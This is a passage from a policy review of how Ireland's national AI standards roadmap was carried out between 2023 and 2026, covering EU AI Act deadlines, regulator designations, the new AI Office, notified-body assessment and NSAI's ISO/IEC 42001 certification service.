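Early coverage was brief and friendly. Gleeson (2023), in *Roadmap for ‘safe and ethical’ use of AI is published by Government*, summarised the official statement for the *Irish Times* and quoted only Larkin. Gleeson wrote that the Roadmap "sets out a number of standards for AI", although it created none and listed those that other bodies had written or were writing. Catherine Barrett, chief executive of Annapolis Analytics, pointed out in a commentary for Cyber Ireland, a cybersecurity industry group, that NSAI was preparing for the AI Act before the EU had passed it. Starting early was a strength of the Roadmap, but it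 also made many of its deadlines provisional.

The Department's August report marked the task of publishing the Roadmap as complete, and in October a minister listed the publication among the strategy's successes in a reply to the Oireachtas. This was accurate, since the strategy required only that a roadmap be published, but work on most of the ten actions still lay ahead.

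## What became of the roadmap's actions, 2023 to 2026

The 2021 strategy had asked NSAI to publish a roadmap but had not committed anyone to carrying out its ten actions. The Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment's October 2024 update, *Ireland’s National AI Strategy* (2024), included an action to implement the roadmap. The Department, NSAI, Enterprise Ireland and IDA Ireland shared responsibility for this action, which had no deadline.

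In the foreword to the update, Dara Calleary promised "the rollout of a standards and certification regime for AI". The Department wrongly stated that developers and users of AI would have to comply with the European standards under the AI Act. These harmonised standards are voluntary, so a company may meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

In 2025 the government consulted the public on a successor to its AI strategy. By July 2026 it had a combined National Digital and AI Strategy. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026) cites this strategy as the policy behind Ireland's new AI legislation.

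### A timetable outside NSAI's control

Four of the ten actions were due before the AI Act applied, which NSAI expected to happen in 2025. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, according to Lynch and Davis (2026) in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a briefing from the Irish parliament's research service. The rules for high-risk AI inside products such as medical devices now apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment that postponed the rules took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original date for stand-alone systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

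Late standards were one of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay. It had given CEN and CENELEC until 30 April 2025 to write the harmonised standards, and they missed the deadline. The Irish Computer Society's *Harmonised Standards for the European Artificial Intelligence Act* (February 2025) still describes the standards in the future tense.

NSAI also lost one of its reasons for a national certification scheme, the proposed AI Liability Directive. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. People harmed by AI will still have the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damage to property and loss of data caused by products, including software. It could help a patient injured by faulty software, but not a job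 applicant unfairly rejected by an algorithm.

### Guidance and the risk assessment tool

NSAI does not appear to have published the guide matching standards to parts of the AI Act, which was due in early 2024. It broke no promise, because it had made the date conditional on the European standards. But the date was never realistic, since the Commission's deadline for those standards was more than a year later. NSAI knew about the Commission's request and included an annex on it in the Roadmap. It could have helped firms prepare early by publishing a provisional guide to existing international standards and revising it as the European ones arrived.

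NSAI has done more on certification, the subject of action 4. On its web page about ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, NSAI tells companies to compare their current practices with the standard, decide who is responsible for AI, set up procedures for assessing its risks, and then ask NSAI for a quotation. An NSAI explainer on the standard also ran in the August 2024 edition of Quality Magazine. However, the certification page is mainly for prospective customers and does not explain the AI Act's conformity assessment procedures, which action 4 was also meant to cover.

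Other organisations have filled some of the gap. The ADAPT Centre's *Interpreting the EU AI Act for Industry* (2023), published three months after the Roadmap, gave companies practical guidance on the law. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment has a question-and-answer page, *The EU AI Act and my organisation*, which includes a question on how the Act categorises AI systems.

That page gives some help with risk categories, but it is not the interactive tool or framework apparently intended under action 10. NSAI had left the tool to a future AI authority, and Ireland had no central AI office until the summer of 2026. There is no sign that the new office has published such a tool, and it may not need to. In October 2025 the Commission launched an online compliance checker, where a company answers questions about its system and gets an indication of which duties apply. The risk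 categories are the same in every EU country, so a small Irish firm would gain little from a separate national version.

### Awareness

NSAI began its awareness work promptly. It announced a two-hour webinar on the AI Act and standards, to be held on 24 November 2023 with CEN, CENELEC and its Danish counterpart, Danish Standards. The speakers were to include representatives of the Commission and Soapbox Labs, one of the small firms on the Top Team. In the announcement, Marita Kinsella, who had edited the Roadmap, invited companies, public bodies, universities and non-governmental organisations to help write AI standards by joining NSAI's national committee or commenting on draft standards through its website.

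The webinar and a few events fit the Roadmap's plan to work with the European bodies on a campaign, but they did not amount to much of one. In October 2024 the Department was still planning a campaign to tell small firms and multinationals about the Act and AI standards. It gave that job to itself, Enterprise Ireland and IDA Ireland, without NSAI. The two agencies already deal with thousands of companies, so they were probably a better choice than NSAI.

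NSAI had said it would "continue to expand" a catalogue of use cases, which implies that one already existed, but no Irish catalogue seems to be public. NSAI may have meant that it would contribute to SC 42's published collection of AI use cases, which the Roadmap cites. NSAI also chose sales of AI standards as one of its indicators, but no sales figures seem to be public.

### Regulators and the AI Office

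Ireland has made the most visible progress on action 7, the national system for overseeing AI. The Department did most of the work, and EU law required much of it.

In March 2025 the government chose a "distributed model", in which existing regulators supervise AI in the sectors they know and a central body coordinates them. The Irish Statute Book's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025) contains the first designations. The minister signed them on 25 July 2025, eight days before the EU's deadline but later than NSAI had hoped.

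By 16 September the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2025) was welcoming 15 authorities to a national committee on implementing the Act, including the Central Bank, the Data Protection Commission and the Workplace Relations Commission. NSAI is not among them. Only two of the 15, the consumer regulator and the medicines regulator, had sent people to the Top Team. Some of the 15 apparently got their legal powers only in 2026, when the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026) added further market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules on AI systems. In an August 2026 editorial, The Irish Times (2026) described the approach as spreading the burden widely.

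The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 gave the regulators their enforcement powers. The government published the bill on 19 June and the president signed it on 21 July. Legislators made no amendments, which Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026) describes as somewhat unusual. Regulators will be able to receive complaints, order companies to comply, seize products and seek fines once the minister brings the relevant sections into operation. The complaints power partly provides the clear procedures that the Top Team's members wanted.

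The same law set up the AI Office of Ireland, or Oifig IS na hÉireann, to coordinate the regulators, give them access to technical experts and act as Ireland's contact point for the Commission. Its first chief executive is Paul Byrne, previously of the Medical Council. The government had appointed the chair and board by early August, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). Lynch and Davis point out that the EU's AI Act does not specifically require such an office. They also note that its independence is limited, because the minister can direct it to follow government policy in some of its work, though not in coordinating the regulators.

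The junior minister for AI, Niamh Smyth, called the office "an important focal point for AI regulation, innovation, and expertise". The office gave Ireland something close to the single focal point that the Top Team's members had wanted, though it did not result from the Roadmap.

Two parts of action 7 are less certain. NSAI wanted Ireland to have clear procedures for designating AI notified bodies, but the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment does not appear to have published any. The Department said in July that the government would introduce further legislation in the autumn, partly because of the EU's amendments.

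### Which systems need a notified body

NSAI planned to become an AI notified body on the assumption that such bodies would assess high-risk systems. Article 43 of the final AI Act, which sets out who assesses each type of system, bears this out for some systems but not for most of the stand-alone ones. The last column of the table shows whether providers must register the system in the EU's public database of high-risk AI.

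| Type of high-risk system | Example | Who assesses it | In the EU database? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Software that picks out known faces in a crowd | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers | Yes |
| Biometric system without such standards, or whose provider has not fully applied them | The same software | A notified body | Yes |
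| Stand-alone system in one of seven other areas | Software that screens job applicants, grades exams or scores borrowers | The provider | Yes, except for critical infrastructure, which has national registration |
| AI in a product that already needs outside assessment under its own EU law | Software that finds possible tumours on scans | Usually the notified body for that product | No |

The seven areas in the third row are critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Providers of AI systems in these areas have to check their own quality management and technical documents against the Act, but do not need an outside certificate. The Commission can extend outside assessment to these areas but has not done so.

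If harmonised standards are missing, the Commission may adopt technical requirements called "common specifications", which would also let biometric companies choose whether to use a notified body. Until either is available, these companies have to use one. The delay in the standards has therefore kept up potential demand for notified bodies in this small part of the market, and demand may fall once the standards arrive.

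Even some of the biometric work would not go to NSAI. When police, immigration or asylum authorities plan to use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, the market surveillance authority for those uses acts as the notified body under the Act. Ireland has designated the Data Protection Commission for this, so if the Irish police bought face recognition software, the Data Protection Commission would assess it.

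For AI in products, the premise is much closer to the truth. AI that is part of a medical device counts as high-risk under this route only if the device itself needs a notified body, and that body checks the AI requirements at the same time. NSAI already assesses medical devices, so it could take on this work without setting up a separate AI business, if it shows it has the necessary competence. Its other two notified-body roles, for measuring instruments and construction products, are less useful here because the laws covering those products are not among those the AI Act lists. The EU's 2026 amendment also took machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules.

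Geraldine Larkin, NSAI's chief executive, was therefore right about medical devices in her foreword but wrong about high-risk AI in general.

The final Act also makes one of the indicators for action 2 meaningless. NSAI planned to count the high-risk systems that an Irish notified body had assessed, as a percentage of all the systems on the Commission's register. But the register covers stand-alone systems, most of which are never assessed by a notified body, and leaves out the products that are. Suppose the register held 1,000 systems and 30 of them were biometric. If an Irish body assessed all 30, the indicator would reach only 3%. If NSAI assessed 50 medical devices containing AI, the indicator would not change. With the duties now postponed, there would be little to count in 2026 anyway.

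### NSAI's certification business

There is no sign that NSAI has become a notified body under the AI Act. Applications are not necessarily public, so it may have applied or be preparing to do so.

Another obstacle in the 2025 regulations is that no Irish notifying authority is responsible for stand-alone biometric systems, the one category for which an Irish body would need a new AI designation. Notifying authorities check the competence and independence of organisations that apply to become notified bodies. Ireland named four, each covering a list of product laws: the enterprise minister, the transport minister, the medicines regulator and the communications regulator. *EU AI Act Update*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists toys, lifts, protective equipment and gas appliances among the enterprise minister's fields. The official summary of the 2026 amendment mentions only market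 surveillance authorities, so the gap for biometric systems may well remain.

NSAI has made more progress with voluntary certification. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and NSAI now certifies organisations to it. Auditors first review an organisation's documents and plans, then return to check how its AI management system works in practice. A certified organisation has surveillance audits, typically every year, and must renew its certificate every three years. NSAI bases the length of the audit on the number of staff who work on AI, then adjusts it for factors such as high-risk uses and reliance on outside suppliers.

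It is unclear when the service began. NSAI's *Request For Quotation Artificial Intelligence Management Systems*, the form companies use to request a price, names the Irish edition of the standard, which NSAI published on 2 April 2026. The current version of the form therefore probably dates from 2026, almost three years after the Roadmap. On its page about the service, NSAI does not say how many companies it has certified or mention accreditation, an independent body's check that a certifier is competent. A large customer that asks its suppliers for certificates may care whether the certifier is accredited.

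NSAI also tells prospective clients that ISO/IEC 42001 certification provides "a ready-made framework to demonstrate compliance" with new AI laws. This overstates how far certification helps with the AI Act. CEN and CENELEC have been writing a different standard for the quality management system that the Act requires, partly because ISO/IEC 42001 was not designed around the Act. NSAI is more careful in its online shop, where it advises buyers of *I.S. EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) to check whether the Official Journal has cited a harmonised standard. The certificate may still be worthwhile for a company that wants outsiders to check how it manages AI.

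Action 3 is about half done. NSAI has a certification service for businesses, which meets part of the action's indicator, but NSAI does not appear to have the legal role that Larkin called strategically important.

### Participation and research

NSAI has good evidence that it acted on action 5, which concerns Irish influence in standards work. From 12 to 14 February 2024, it co-hosted the ninth plenary of the European committee on AI standards at Microsoft's offices in Dublin. More than 80 international experts attended, according to NSAI's *Ireland hosts plenary sessions on standards development in AI*. It was the committee's first plenary since EU negotiators had reached a provisional deal on the AI Act (NSAI, 2024).

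Hosting the meeting gave Ireland visibility and probably made attendance cheaper for Irish experts. It does not show how many of the 80 attendees were Irish or whether they changed any draft. NSAI also listed AI among its main areas of international ICT standards work in 2024 and 2025, but Ireland had been active in AI standards since 2018, so its level of activity may not have changed.

It is harder to judge whether the national committee became more diverse, as action 6 intended, because NSAI does not appear to have published a breakdown of its members that would allow a comparison between 2023 and 2026. The November 2023 invitation to non-governmental organisations was a sensible start, and anyone with an interest could comment on draft standards online. NSAI would have had to do something for small firms even without the roadmap, because EU law requires national standards bodies to make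 it easier for such firms to take part and to produce yearly reports such as NSAI's *SME Annual Report 2025* (2026).

There is no obvious public evidence that NSAI acted on Action 8, which concerned funding for experts from small organisations, research and civil society. NSAI had promised to investigate funding, and it may have done so privately and decided against a scheme.

The record on research is slightly better. On the first day of the February 2024 plenary, NSAI and the ADAPT centre held a panel discussion at Trinity Business School, where ADAPT researchers also demonstrated their work. Dave Lewis, then ADAPT's interim director, said the centre was contributing to European and international AI standards through NSAI. But ADAPT had worked with NSAI since well before the Roadmap, so this is evidence more of a continuing partnership than of a new one.

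Action 9 was meant to increase the share of Irish research proposals that included work on standards. NSAI had planned to do this with Science Foundation Ireland, which became part of a new agency, Research Ireland, in August 2024. Neither NSAI nor the funders seem to have published figures on the share. Research Ireland would be best placed to produce them, because it receives the proposals.
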